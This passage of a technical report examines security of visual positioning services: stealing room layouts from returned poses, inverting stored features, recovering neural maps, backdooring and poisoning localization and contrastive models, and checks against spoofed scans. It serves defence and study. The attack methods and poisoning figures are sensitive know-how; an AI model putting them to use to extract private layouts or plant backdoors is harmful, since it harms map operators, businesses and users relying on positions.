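An object that moves after people have scanned it could cause longer-lasting errors. Suppose a builder puts up a fence printed with a detailed picture, several people scan the street, and the builder then moves the fence 5 metres along the pavement. If most of the matches in a later photograph are on the fence, RANSAC will return a pose that is 5 metres wrong. Every visitor with a similar view will get the same error until someone updates the map, even though every scan was genuine and the builder meant no harm.

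## Theft and manipulation of localization maps and models

A finished map can also be a target. A thief might want to learn what is inside a private building or avoid the cost of rescanning a city. A saboteur with write access could change the map, or the neural network used in its place, without submitting any scans. A stolen map reveals more about a hospital's storerooms, which few people can enter, than about a statue in a public square, which anyone can film.

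### Learning a room's layout from returned poses

A service can keep its map secret, but it has to return poses to be useful. Chelani, Sattler and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Representations are not Enough*, recovered the layout of rooms from those poses alone. Their attack exploits the software's tolerance for differences in appearance. Operators want this tolerance so that the software can recognise a chair in dim light or with a coat over its back, but it also lets the software match similar chairs that have never been in the room.

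The attacker collects many images of one object from different sides and runs SfM on them to get a small 3D model and the pose of each image relative to the object. The attacker then sends the same images to the service. If the mapped room contains a similar object, the service matches many of the images to it and returns their poses in the room's coordinates.

Each image now has one pose relative to the attacker's object and another relative to the room. Together, the two poses show where the object would stand in the room. For example, if the attacker took an image from 2 metres in front of a chair, and the service places that camera 3 metres from the north wall and facing the wall, the room's chair should be about a metre from the wall.

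One such answer is unreliable, because the service may have matched only a chair leg. The attack therefore computes a position from each image, counts how many other images agree with it, and averages the positions in the largest group that agrees. This is close to what RANSAC does with matches. The share of images that agree also helps show whether the room contains the object, since images of an absent object tend to produce scattered poses. The researchers set the threshold for this decision using rooms whose contents they already knew.

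They mapped seven furnished display rooms in an IKEA store, using 1,000 to 2,500 images for each. They then filmed 38 objects of the same models elsewhere in the store, often in a different colour or size, with 100 to 200 images per object. Their own server, running a research program for visual localization called HLoc, stood in for the service.

In a typical result, a room contained 5 of the 38 objects. The attack found three of them and wrongly reported about four others as present, a precision of about 0.4. Random guessing would have given 0.19.

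The table gives averages over the seven rooms. Two positions count as agreeing if they were within half a metre and 30 degrees of each other. The software that works best under changed conditions is at the top.

| Features and matching | Reported objects that were really there | Objects in the room that the attack found |
|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint with SuperGlue | 41% | 61% |
| R2D2 with nearest-neighbour matching | 36% | 54% |
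| SIFT with nearest-neighbour matching | 28% | 40% |

The objects in the attacker's images don't have to be the same models as those in the real room. In a test on a generic office, the researchers used their own images of a door, a whiteboard, a chair, a bookshelf and a desk with a computer. The attack put them close to the right places, although some had quite different shapes. The researchers judged these positions by eye, reasonably arguing that an intruder could still work out where the kitchen is from a misplaced oven.

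The experiment made the attack easier by letting the attacker know the map's scale, adjust the agreement limits for each object, and learn what to expect from other rooms in the same store. A large VPS would also use GPS to narrow its search, so the attacker would have to send a location with each image. The campus test by Slocum and colleagues suggests that this is a weak barrier, because Google's live service accepted false GPS readings. Neither team combined the two attacks.

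Chelani and colleagues tested whether a service could defend itself by refusing images that show only one object. They counted the objects that supplied at least 10% as many inliers as the leading object, but found no threshold for this count that rejected most of the attacker's images and kept the genuine ones. An attacker's picture of a monitor usually includes part of a desk, and an honest user may well photograph a single object. The service would also need to record which object each map point belongs to, and that record would help anyone who broke in.

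### Rebuilding images from stored features

A thief who gets the map itself can learn much more. A classic map stores only 3D points and their descriptors, but a neural network can turn these into recognisable pictures. The attacker chooses a viewpoint, projects the points into it, and places each descriptor at the resulting pixel. An inversion network, trained on pairs of such sparse grids and real photographs, then reconstructs the full image. The features in a user's query are even easier to invert because they come with their pixel positions.

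Storing fewer points degrades the reconstructed pictures but also makes localization less accurate. Researchers therefore tried hiding the points' positions while leaving the descriptors unchanged, an approach called geometric obfuscation. In its simplest form, the phone replaces each image point with a randomly oriented line through it. The server can still test a pose by checking whether the matching map point projects onto the line, but the inversion network no longer has a pixel position for the descriptor.

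Chelani, Benbihi and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscation Based Privacy Preserving Representations are Recoverable Using Neighborhood Information*, found a weakness shared by all the schemes of this kind that existed then. Suppose twenty features crowd around a shop sign. Their lines point in all directions, but every one of them crosses the small area of the sign, and away from it they spread apart. The original position of a feature is therefore likely to be near the point x on its own line that minimizes

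Σⱼ d(x, ℓⱼ)²

where ℓⱼ are the lines of the neighbouring features and d is the shortest distance from x to each line.

The attacker still has to work out which features were neighbours, and can do so from the descriptors because some kinds of feature tend to occur together, as the corners of a window do. The researchers trained a network on 309,000 images of indoor scenes to predict neighbours from descriptors alone. In indoor images of 640 by 480 pixels with SuperPoint features, the full attack placed 53% of the hidden points within 10 pixels of their true positions and 86% within 25. With the older SIFT features, the figures were 47% and 68%. The rebuilt pictures were imperfect, but the objects in them were recognisable.

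They ran the full attack only on 2D image points, because their network could handle a few thousand descriptors at once and a 3D map usually has several hundred thousand. For maps, they supplied lists of neighbours containing a known share of errors. The table shows the percentage of map points they recovered to within 10 centimetres in seven indoor scenes.

| What replaces each map point | All neighbours correct | Half correct | One fifth correct |
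|---|---|---|---|
| A line through two map points | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| A line to one of two shared centres | 95% | 92% | 79% |
| A plane, with the map split over three servers | 93% | 83% | 21% |
| A point that has swapped one coordinate with another point | 88% | 68% | 31% |

Planes and swapped coordinates gave real protection only when the lists of predicted neighbours were inaccurate. In the 2D tests, 70 to 80% of the predicted neighbours were correct for SuperPoint, but only about 35% for SIFT. This could be a reason for an operator to keep SIFT, despite its somewhat less accurate localization, until someone trains a network that predicts neighbours better.

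In April 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed a way of drawing the lines that defeats this particular attack. They fix two anchor points, at the top and bottom of the image's vertical midline, then draw a line from each feature in the left half to the top anchor and from each feature in the right half to the bottom one. Neighbouring lines in the left half cross at the top anchor, so the sum above is zero there, and the attack returns the anchor instead of the feature. Near the midline, lines to different anchors are almost parallel, so tiny errors put the computed point far outside the image.

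Kim and colleagues tested the scheme against an attacker who had a perfect list of neighbours. In indoor scenes, the recovered points were still wrong by 330 pixels on average, compared with 6 pixels for random lines. Rebuilt images scored 7.0 dB, down from 13.9 dB with random lines and 15.9 dB with no protection. The scheme also withstood an attack by the server, which used the features that had matched the map to look for those that had not, such as features on people passing by.

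The scheme restores privacy for the user's query but leaves the stored map as an ordinary point cloud. It does not protect against the 2023 attack, which needs only the returned poses. It also makes localization less accurate for honest users, as shown by results on a large city data set, which give the percentage of images that each method located within the stated error.

| Method | Day, 25 cm and 2° | Night, 25 cm and 2° | Night, 5 m and 10° |
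|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86.5% | 70.4% | 94.9% |
| Random lines | 79.9% | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Lines to two anchors | 41.0% | 13.3% | 38.8% |

A tourist might accept a second or third localization attempt in exchange for privacy, but an operator of delivery robots that work after dark almost certainly would not.

### Training a copy on a service's answers

A rival could also photograph a place, send every image to the service, and train a network on the images using the returned poses as labels. None of the studies discussed here copied a VPS this way, so the likely results have to be inferred.

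The copy would probably be worse than a map the rival could make without the service. Nasypanyi, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Weights*, describe networks that predict a pose directly from an image as limited in accuracy and hard to scale. Anyone who has the photographs can run SfM on them instead. SfM can't place the resulting map in the operator's coordinate system, but the rival can do that with the poses the service returns, without surveying the site. If each pose is wrong by 20 centimetres in a random direction, fitting the rival's map to 100 of them reduces the error in its position to roughly 20/√100 = 2 centimetres.

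This is practical for a few valuable places. For a million places at 500 images each, the rival would need 500 million photographs and as many queries. Copying a large geospatial model would be a different task, because the model is valuable for handling places where it has little data, and poses from well-mapped squares reveal little about that ability.

### What neural maps reveal about their scans

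A map made by scene coordinate regression has no list of points to invert. ACE, which Niantic's researchers published in 2023, is a network that stores a place in as little as 4 megabytes. They called its maps privacy-preserving, and others made the same claim about similar networks.

Nasypanyi and colleagues tested that claim by feeding such networks ordinary photographs unrelated to the mapped place. A network of this type has learned coordinates from only one scene, so it tends to return points on or near that scene's surfaces even when shown something else. Individual points are often wrong, but the errors scatter while the correct points cluster in the same places. The attack divides space into small cubes, 2 centimetres wide for indoor scenes, and keeps those where points repeatedly land.

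An attacker who can feed features directly into the part of the network that stores the scene can also filter out bad points. The attack adds a little random noise εₖ to a feature f several times and measures how far the predicted point moves:

s = (1/(n − 1)) Σₖ ‖g(f + εₖ) − x̄‖²

Here g is the scene's network, n is the number of noisy versions, and x̄ is the average of their predicted points. A low s suggests that the network's training data included something similar, so the attack keeps the most stable 20% of predictions. An attacker who has the weights can also adjust f to reduce s.

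The main score, F1, combines how many of the recovered points are correct with how much of the scene they cover. On seven indoor scenes stored in ACE, with a tolerance of 5 centimetres, F1 was 83% for an attacker who could only submit images and see the predicted points, 90% with access to the features, and 94% with access to the weights. The researchers compared the points with the network's own output for its training images, so the scores measure how much of the stored geometry was recovered, which is slightly different from how well the points fit the real room.

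Outdoor places were harder. Even with the weights, the score for ACE was 59% at 10 centimetres and 86% at 30. The scores for three other networks were between 26% and 35% at 10 centimetres. In general, the networks that located cameras more accurately also leaked more, so an operator has to weigh accuracy against leakage.

The researchers also rebuilt images of the indoor scenes, with approximate colours. These scored about 15 dB, just below the 16 dB they quote for images rebuilt from recovered feature points. Room layouts and larger objects were recognisable.

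These results bear on Niantic Spatial's statement to Kotaku in June 2026, during the dispute over military drones, that its models were "not a copy of or a means of accessing the underlying scans". The company's web page *Real-world foundation models for physical AI* describes a positioning system powered by 50 million neural networks with 150 trillion parameters in total. The networks average 3 million parameters each, or about 6 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. They are about the right size to be neural maps like ACE, although size alone doesn't prove that they work the same way.

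The first half of the statement fits the research, since nobody recovered an original frame and a 15 dB picture is only a rough likeness. The second half is harder to accept if "models" includes the local networks, because someone who obtained an ACE network could recover much of the scanned geometry, and a blurred impression of how the place looked, without seeing the scans.

However, the attack needs either the network or a service that returns predicted coordinates. Nasypanyi and colleagues left attacks on pose-only services to future work. The company also pointed out that the players' scans showed public places such as statues and fountains, whose shapes are not secret. This should be less reassuring to a business that has had its warehouse scanned.

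Networks that output only a pose may leak information in a different way, by revealing where contributors walked. Given unrelated photographs, they would presumably return poses similar to those in their training data. Nasypanyi and colleagues didn't test this.

A thief could easily copy a single network, which is small enough to email. All 50 million would fill about 300 terabytes, and moving that much data out of a company should attract attention. A drone or robot that works without a connection must carry the maps it needs, so someone who steals the machine may also get the maps and access to their weights, the kind of access that gave the best reconstructions.

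### Query limits, coarser answers and refusals

An operator can slow theft through queries by limiting how many images each account may send. Searching one room for all 38 objects in the 2023 experiment took between 3,800 and 7,600 images. A visitor who uses an augmented-reality app for ten minutes at one query a second sends 600. A daily limit of 1,000 would therefore rarely affect visitors and would stretch the attack over four to eight days, or less than a day for someone with ten Sybil accounts. But a delivery robot that sends one image a second from each of four cameras makes 115,200 queries in eight hours. The operator would have to exempt the robot's account, and an attacker who stole that account could then avoid the limit.

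Query limits offer almost no protection if the service returns coordinates as well as poses. If it returns one 3D point for every 8-by-8-pixel block of a 640-by-480 image, each query yields 4,800 points, and 300 queries yield more than a million. Nasypanyi and colleagues needed only a few hundred photographs for a good reconstruction when they had access to the features. Most users lose nothing if the service returns only the pose, but the server must then do the RANSAC work that a phone could otherwise do.

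Making the poses less exact hurts honest users more than it hurts a patient attacker. If the service adds a random error of 1 metre to every answer, a visitor may see a virtual arrow on the wrong side of a doorway. An attacker who knows the relative positions of 100 images can average the errors down to about 10 centimetres. Giving each account its own fixed offset would resist averaging, but two people with different offsets could no longer see a shared hologram in the same place.

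A better compromise may be for the operator of a service like Niantic Spatial's VPS 2.0 to offer unknown accounts only the broad mode and reserve the precise one for customers it can identify. New users would not have the feature that makes the service attractive, at least until they proved who they were.

The service can also refuse to answer when a match is doubtful. Honest users would be refused most often at night or after building work, when few of their matches survive. This would weaken the attack but not stop it. In the IKEA rooms, the share of objects found fell from 61% with the most tolerant software to 40% with the least tolerant. Nasypanyi and colleagues suggest altering the network's output, controlling access and changing the training so that the network stores less recoverable detail, but had not yet tested these measures.

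### Using a stolen copy to prepare other attacks

A stolen copy lets an attacker practise on a private computer, where no query limit applies and nobody else sees the failed attempts. Some of the image attacks described earlier need hundreds of thousands of queries or full access to the network, and a stolen copy allows both.

An attacker can also use the copy to plan physical attacks, by finding places where a single shopfront supplies most of the matches. Covering that shopfront should work against the real service too, because it hides the features from the camera whatever software the service runs.

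Altered images are less certain to transfer. They should work on the real service if the attacker has an exact copy and the operator hasn't updated the original. An imitation trained on returned poses would have different weights, so images altered to mislead it might have little effect on the original, as in Qiao and colleagues' tests. Designs like ACE may be more exposed, because ACE uses one public feature extractor for every place and trains only a small network for each scene. An attacker could develop an attack on the extractor without stealing anything, and it could in principle work wherever an operator uses that extractor.

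### Backdoors and altered weights

Someone who can change the map files can mislead every user at once. If a saboteur moves all the points in a map 2 metres east, every pose will be 2 metres wrong, but the inliers and the reprojection error will stay the same. Shifting all of a neural map's outputs by 2 metres would have the same effect. This crude change is easy to detect by testing the system with a few photographs taken from known positions, or by checking the file's digital signature.

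A model with a backdoor is meant to pass such tests, because it gives correct answers unless a chosen trigger, such as a pattern on a poster, appears in the image. An attacker can plant the backdoor by editing the model's weights or by contributing to its training data.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) is the classic demonstration of how little data it takes to poison a model. The models it tested learn to give an image and its caption similar numerical summaries. Three false captions among 3 million training examples put a chosen image into a chosen wrong category 40% of the time. Three were enough because the model partly memorises its training data and the honest examples contained no competing captions for that image. In a data set of 15 million, the same proportion of false examples succeeded 20% of the time.

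A backdoor needed more false examples, because it had to work on any image containing a small checkerboard. Altering 300 of the 3 million examples made it work half the time. The models' ordinary accuracy did not fall measurably, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

After the poisoning, pairs of images with the checkerboard had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. This is particularly relevant to place recognition, which also compares summaries of whole images. If a place recognition network had such a backdoor, a query that included the trigger might retrieve stored images of another place that also contained it. The next stage would limit the damage, because few other features would match and RANSAC would usually find no convincing pose, so the user would more often get no position than a false one.

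The figure of three examples probably doesn't apply to maps, because an attacker can write any caption, whereas a scan's label is a pose that has to fit the poses of overlapping images. SfM or the merging step may discard a scan that doesn't fit. This safeguard is missing where nobody else has scanned the place.

In a later experiment, Zhao, Wang and Mao put a backdoor in a localization network that reads radio signals instead of images (*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Massive MIMO Localization*, 2023). The network locates a device from the directions and delays of signals at a base station with many antennas. Using a public data set of simulated signals, they added a trigger, either one altered value or faint noise, to some training examples and labeled those examples with a false position chosen by the attacker.

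In a simulated conference room, the error was about 0.95 metres without an attack. A strong enough trigger raised it to about 20 metres, even when only 0.5% or 1% of the training examples were false. One would expect an error of that size if the network returned the attacker's chosen position nearly every time. Readings without the trigger still gave accurate positions in most settings. With the faintest noise, however, the indoor network was about 20 metres wrong on clean data too, which any routine test would have caught.

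The chosen position was far outside the 10-by-11-metre room, so a check against the room's boundaries would have exposed this backdoor. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a shift of a metre or two, which would be harder to notice and more useful for steering a robot off a pavement. They also describe backdoors planted by editing a model's weights or structure, but they tested only poisoned data. Editing the weights would better suit an attacker who had already got into a server, or who published a free feature extractor in the hope that a mapping company would use it.

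None of these experiments involved a large geospatial model, so they don't show whether an attacker could extract one place's layout from such a model, copy the model using its answers, or plant a backdoor in it with uploaded scans. Niantic Spatial has described a vision in which its local networks would contribute to a large model. If it builds the model that way, a tampered local network might also affect the large model, though this too needs testing.

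A hundred false scans might be enough to poison a data set even as large as Niantic Spatial's, which has 30 billion images. At 300 frames each, they would supply 30,000 images, or one in a million, the same proportion as the three in 3 million in Carlini and Terzis's work. The comparison is loose, because Niantic Spatial's data set is 2,000 times larger than the largest one they used and the models do different things. But Fortune reported that the company uses players' scans to help its models handle poorer data, so a false scan among them might have more influence than its share of the images suggests.

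## Checking the device, the capture and the contributor

Someone who wants to send a mapping service a hundred false scans needs phones and cameras, or software that imitates them. The operator can check the upload and the sender's record for signs of a fake before comparing the scan with the map or other people's scans. The table lists the main checks.

| Check | What goes in | What it tests | What it stops | What defeats it |
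|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | A signed statement from the phone | Whether the device and app are genuine | Scripts and most emulators | A genuine phone filming a screen |
| Signed capture record | An image, its details and a signature | Whether anything changed after capture | Edited images or coordinates | A screen, or false GPS signals |
| Motion agreement | Video and motion readings | Whether both show the same movement | A recorded video fed to the app | Forged readings that match the video |
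| Parallax or depth | Several views, or a depth image | Whether the scene has depth | Flat pictures | A rendered 3D scene |
| Random instructions | Movements requested during the scan | Whether the camera followed them | Videos prepared in advance | Rendering in real time |
| Image detectors | Pixels | Traces of screens, editing or AI generation | Crude fakes | Good displays and new software |
| Contributor limits | Account and device records | Unusual volume or past fakes | Mass uploads | Patience, or many phones |

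### What a phone can prove about itself

Device attestation is a cryptographic statement from a device's hardware or operating system that the device and app are unmodified. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* explains how this works with its App Attest service. The mapping company's server sends the app a single-use random number. The phone creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. Apple certifies the public key in a statement tied to the random number. The server checks the certificate, the number and the app's identity, then stores the public key.

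From then on, the app can sign each upload with its private key. A counter increases with every signature, so the server can reject an old upload that somebody sends again. If the signature covers the video, changing a frame afterwards invalidates it.

Google's equivalent, Play Integrity, offers three levels of assurance, defined in *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. The basic verdict means the check ran on a physical Android device, although Google can't guarantee that the device isn't answering for a virtual one. The device verdict requires a certified operating system and a lock that prevents the phone from starting a modified system. The strong verdict also requires a security update within the past year. An operator worried about Sybil accounts should want at least the device verdict.

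Attestation would have been a serious obstacle to the 1,000 scripted vehicles on Waze, but the real phones in a device farm can pass it. *Digital Eyes on the Road* (2026), a study of false traffic data, lists device farms as a source of fake vehicles, along with emulators and scripts. Apple lets developers check how many certified keys a device has created, which can help expose one phone signing for many accounts.

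Apple warns in *DeviceCheck* that App Attest can't definitively identify a phone with a compromised operating system. On such a phone, an attacker might replace the camera's images before they reach an unmodified app. Attestation also does little for a service like Mapillary, which accepts files from dashcams and professional rigs through a desktop program.

### Signed pictures of a screen

A signed capture record protects the picture itself. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera that supports the format computes a hash, a short number that changes if the image changes. It signs the hash together with details such as the time, the device and sometimes the location. Editing software can add a signed entry describing its changes.

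Such a record would have helped against the attacks on Mapillary by Slocum and colleagues. If its signature covered both the image and the coordinates, swapping the coordinates or pasting in a stop sign would invalidate it. However, a forger can remove the record, so the operator would have to refuse unsigned images, which would exclude everyone whose camera can't sign them.

Suppose the attacker points a phone at a monitor showing a photograph of a fountain. The phone is genuine, the app is unmodified, and the pixels come straight from the camera's sensor, so the attestation and the capture record are both valid. Neither records whether the camera was facing a fountain or a picture of one.

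The signed location can also be wrong. In *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) broadcast imitation satellite and Wi-Fi signals around ordinary phones in a controlled setting. A phone in Europe then calculated its location as Hong Kong, and its satellite, Wi-Fi and combined positions all agreed. An unmodified app on that phone would still sign the false coordinates. They propose calculating many positions from different subsets of the signals and comparing them with motion sensor readings. An attacker can rarely block every genuine signal, so some subsets should still give the true position.

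Hivemapper, which pays drivers in digital tokens for dashcam images, has also looked for evidence of location beyond GPS. Its *Why is location verification important?* describes an earlier dashcam that recorded nearby hotspots on the Helium wireless network. If a driver claimed to be on a San Francisco avenue but had detected none of the hotspots that other drivers detected there, staff would review the images before processing them. This worked only where Helium had coverage.

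### Motion and parallax

A phone's gyroscope measures how fast the phone turns, and software can calculate the same turn from the video. If the video shows a 30-degree turn but the gyroscope records none, the images probably didn't come from that phone's camera at that moment. This check should catch a recorded video that a virtual camera feeds to the app, unless the attacker also supplies matching sensor readings.

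The turning test won't catch someone who moves a real phone in front of a still picture on a monitor, because the picture swings across the frame just as a real scene would. Catching this takes a test for depth. When a camera moves, all points on one flat surface shift between two images according to a single formula:

x′ ∝ K(R + t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹x

Here x and x′ are the positions of a point in the two images, and K converts between directions and pixels. R and t are the camera's rotation and shift, n is the direction the surface faces, and d is the surface's distance from the camera. If the formula fits nearly all the matches with a single set of values, either the scene is flat or the camera rotated without shifting.

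Rejecting every flat scene would exclude legitimate scans, since Niantic Spatial's *How to Create a Public Location*, a guide to its older service, recommended murals and building façades as subjects. The formula depends on the shift t and the distance d only through their ratio, t/d. Moving 10 centimetres in front of a monitor half a metre away gives a ratio of 0.2, the same as moving 1 metre in front of a mural 5 metres away. The images alone therefore can't distinguish the two, but the motion sensors can, because they measure the shift.

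Phones measure such shifts well only over short periods. An accelerometer with a constant error b gives a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.05 metres per second squared, the position error is 2.5 centimetres after one second, so the phone can still tell a shift of 10 centimetres from one of a metre. After ten seconds the error is 2.5 metres, which would make the comparison useless. An operator should therefore make the comparison over many short stretches of the scan. A large screen several metres away would still be hard to distinguish from a mural.

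Over the Reality (OVER), a company that pays people to map places with their phones, already collects images suitable for detecting spoofed scans. According to OVER's *Tips and tricks on how to generate an high quality OVRMap*, its app guides users around a grid on the ground, takes a picture only when the viewpoint changes, and requires at least 400 pictures. OVER does this to improve its maps, but someone filming a single photograph on a monitor would also struggle to provide views from all around a statue.

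### Random instructions during a scan

The server could also request movements that the user can't predict, such as a step to the left followed by a tilt upwards. If it requests five movements, each chosen at random from four options, a video prepared in advance has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching. The server has to limit retries. Someone who can render a 3D model in real time can still follow the instructions.

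Slocum and colleagues suggest a simpler version, asking users for more images from different distances and angles, though they acknowledge that this is more work for honest users. They also suggest putting printed QR codes at the location and changing them regularly, so that a forger needs recent images of the place. They tested neither idea. A shopping centre could maintain QR codes for its own map, but nobody is likely to maintain them on every street corner.

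### The depth camera and its false alarms

Slocum and colleagues tested a depth camera using Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset, which records a colour image and a depth image that gives the distance to each point. They collected 300 pairs of images in each of 15 real scenes, then used the headset to record photographs of the same scenes displayed on 11-, 32- and 55-inch monitors. They trained a neural network on 12 scenes to judge whether the user was really there and tested it on the other three.

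The network had a precision of 84.22% and a recall of 79.99%. If "fake" was the category being measured, it detected about 80% of the fakes, and about 84% of the images it flagged were fake. The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 79.35%. That precision and recall would normally give an F1 score of 82%, so the researchers may have averaged the scores differently. The test used only three scenes, so one unusual room could have changed the results considerably.

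The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate. If the test contained equal numbers of real and fake images, the two figures imply a rate of about 15%. Real uploads would contain far fewer fakes. If p is the share of uploads that are fake, r the share of fakes detected and f the share of genuine uploads flagged by mistake, the probability that a flagged upload is fake is

P = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are fake. A check with an 80% detection rate and a 15% false-alarm rate would flag 80 of the fakes and 14,985 of the 99,900 genuine uploads, so only about 1 in 190 flagged uploads would be fake. For half of the flagged uploads to be fake, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%.

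A second check with the same accuracy would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the depth camera's. If the operator flagged only uploads that failed both checks, it would catch 64 fakes and flag about 2,250 genuine uploads, so 1 in 36 flagged uploads would be fake. But it would miss 16 more fakes than with the depth camera alone. Asking for another scan after a failed check would be much fairer than banning the contributor.

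Many phones have no depth sensor, and Niantic did not require one for its older service. A sensor with a range of a few metres could not measure a façade across a square, but it could detect a flat surface at arm's length.

### Detecting screens, edits and generated images

Even without a depth sensor, software can look for signs that an image is a photograph of a screen. Photographing a monitor often produces moiré, a ripple pattern that appears when the pixel grids of the monitor and the camera overlap. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes a detector that missed 0.89% of photographs taken of screens and wrongly flagged 1.78% of originals. If 1 in 1,000 uploads were fake, about 1 in 19 flagged uploads would be fake, ten times the proportion with the depth camera.

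Most of the training examples were phone photographs displayed on a screen and photographed again with a phone. The detector sometimes missed photographs of professional displays taken under controlled lighting, and it could wrongly flag genuine photographs that had been heavily processed. Printed photographs need separate tests.

A scan contains many images, which could make this kind of detector more reliable. At these error rates, it would flag about 5 frames in a genuine 300-frame scan and about 297 in a fake one. If the errors were independent, almost any threshold between those numbers would separate genuine scans from fake ones. But a phone that sharpens every frame in the same way could cause false alarms throughout a scan, so results for single photographs don't give the error rate for scans.

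Other detectors look for signs of editing, such as a pasted stop sign whose image noise differs from the surrounding street's, or for patterns left by AI image generators. Compression can remove these traces, and a new generator may leave different ones. Filming a generated video from a screen also changes its pixels and can add moiré patterns. *Through the Lens* (2025) tests deepfake detectors on videos refilmed this way, which is more realistic than testing them on the original files. A detector designed for deepfakes may still perform poorly on footage of streets. An operator could use these detectors to choose scans for review, but a clean result is weak evidence that a scan is genuine.

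### Limits on devices and accounts

Limiting how many scans each phone can contribute works even against fakes that look perfect, but it protects busy places much better than quiet ones. In the earlier example of a busy fountain, an attacker needed 67 false scans to make up a quarter of the total. If an operator accepts one scan of each place per phone per month, submitting those scans within a month would take 67 phones, which would cost $3,350 at an assumed $50 each. At the back entrance, which has two genuine scans, three phones costing $150 would provide a majority.

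Deleting an account or reinstalling the app shouldn't reset such a limit. Apple lets a developer store two bits per device, enough to mark a phone as fraudulent. Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* describes a similar feature that stores three values. The Android Developers Blog (2025) reports that the feature works even after someone resets the phone, and that another signal identifies devices making unusually many attestation requests.

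A contributor's history also provides evidence, but a simple average is easy to exploit. Suppose the score is the number of good scans plus one, divided by the total number of scans plus two. After 50 good scans it is 98%, and one detected fake lowers it only to 96%. Someone could build a good record elsewhere and then submit a false scan of the place they want to attack. A serious fake should lower the score far more than one good scan raises it, and the operator should still check trusted contributors occasionally.

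### What mapping companies say they do

Hivemapper's *Map Data Structure and Verification* describes a system of this kind. Each new Bee, the company's dashcam, starts with low trust. Hivemapper may limit its early contributions or require more agreement from other devices before paying for them. It doesn't pay twice for devices travelling in the same vehicle. In areas with few devices, contributors may wait longer or earn less because nobody else can confirm what they recorded.

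It's unclear how much of this is in operation. Hivemapper's *MIP-20*, a page about a planned rule change, lists comparing observations from several Bees as discussed but not yet formally proposed. Hivemapper's *Usable Imagery* says that images must match their reported location and that contributors aren't paid for rejected images.

OVER relies more on staff. Under OVER's *map2earn™ reward program rules* (2024), employees manually compare a map's stated position with GPS and other sources before the map can earn a reward. OVER's *How to earn rewards when you Map The World in 3D* (2023) says that users need ten approved maps before each withdrawal, and must prove their identity to withdraw tokens to a blockchain. The direct reward for mapping a landmark was $0.90, so ten maps would earn $9. They would require at least 4,000 pictures. If only half of a user's fake maps passed review, the user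 would need about 20 maps and 8,000 pictures to earn the same $9.

These rules discourage people who want money, but a saboteur can give up the reward. OVER's 2024 rules let people make maps outside the reward programme without any quality review. Since 2025 the company has extended its positioning service with images from the open collections Mapillary and Panoramax. A false upload to either collection could therefore bypass OVER's own review, unless the company checks imported images separately.

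Manual review suits a fairly small collection. OVER had 200,000 maps by March 2026, and at an assumed five minutes each, one full-time employee would need about eight years to review them. Mapillary, with its far larger collection, relies partly on users to report wrong locations. Mapillary's *How to report an image* says errors of less than 30 metres are acceptable. That tolerance is reasonable for ordinary GPS, but it allows the small shifts that would be most dangerous to a positioning service.

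Niantic's older service required at least ten scans of a place that passed quality checks, with at least five hours between the oldest and the newest. It used most of them to build the map and kept the rest to test it. The time gap ensured some variety in lighting, but the published requirements did not mention different contributors. If one person supplied all ten scans and faked them, the test scans would contain the same false information as the map. Niantic's *Wayfarer abuse enforcement ladder policy* sets increasing penalties, up to permanent removal, for people who submit fake data to its map, but the company can apply them only after it detects the fake data.

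Niantic Spatial has since changed who can use a contributed map. In the forum thread *Public Wayspots?*, an employee said that the public map was no longer available and that only members of the same organisation could use a location. The company planned to bring public places back but had no timetable. For now, a false scan should mostly harm the organisation whose member uploaded it. If the public map returns, users will again be relying on scans from contributors they don't know.

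### Privacy and older phones

Stricter checks require keeping more data about contributors. A history of scans can reveal where someone lives and works, and a permanent mark on a phone could affect whoever buys it second-hand. *Data Protection and Privacy*, from Bee Maps, the business that sells Hivemapper's map data, describes the network as private and anonymous. Drivers can set zones, such as the streets around their home, where the dashcam stops recording. Bee Maps never receives the locations of these zones. This protects privacy, but it also means Bee Maps can't tell whether a gap in a track is a privacy zone or part of a drive that someone cut out.

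Mapillary's *Image privacy* explains that people can delete their accounts and leave their images online anonymously. If the company also deletes the link between those images, it can no longer use one fake to find others from the same account. It could keep a private random identifier for each former account, though someone might still recognise the person from their routes.

Device checks also exclude honest people. When Google began requiring a recent security update for a strong verdict, it estimated that the number of strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5%. Phones without Google Play can't use the service. An operator that accepted only strong verdicts would probably end up with a less complete map in places where people keep their phones longer, even though a missing update is poor evidence that a scan is fake.

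Ordinary quality checks can already reject good images. In the forum thread *A large number of photos will be deleted from the uploaded photos*, a Mapillary contributor complained that the service had rejected eight photographs for having the same position. The contributor had taken them from almost the same spot, but facing different ways or using different zoom settings.

Google suggests requiring additional verification from less trusted devices instead of blocking them. A mapping service could accept a scan from an old phone but keep it out of the public map until another person's scan confirmed it, though this might take a year on a street that few people scan.

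## Comparing a new scan with the map and with other contributors

A forger with a genuine phone and a clean record can pass every check on the device and the account. To catch that person, the operator has to compare the scan with what it already knows about the place. A careful operator could do so in this order:

1. Hold the new scan apart, so that it can't yet affect anyone's position.
2. Localize its images against a part of the map that the operator trusts.
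3. Compare the resulting poses with the location and movement that the phone reported.
4. Test whether the scan's geometry fits other scans of the place.
5. Wait for an unrelated contributor to confirm whatever is new in it.
6. Merge it with the map.

Niantic and several groups of robotics researchers have described most of these steps separately, but their work doesn't show the whole sequence running on a deployed VPS.

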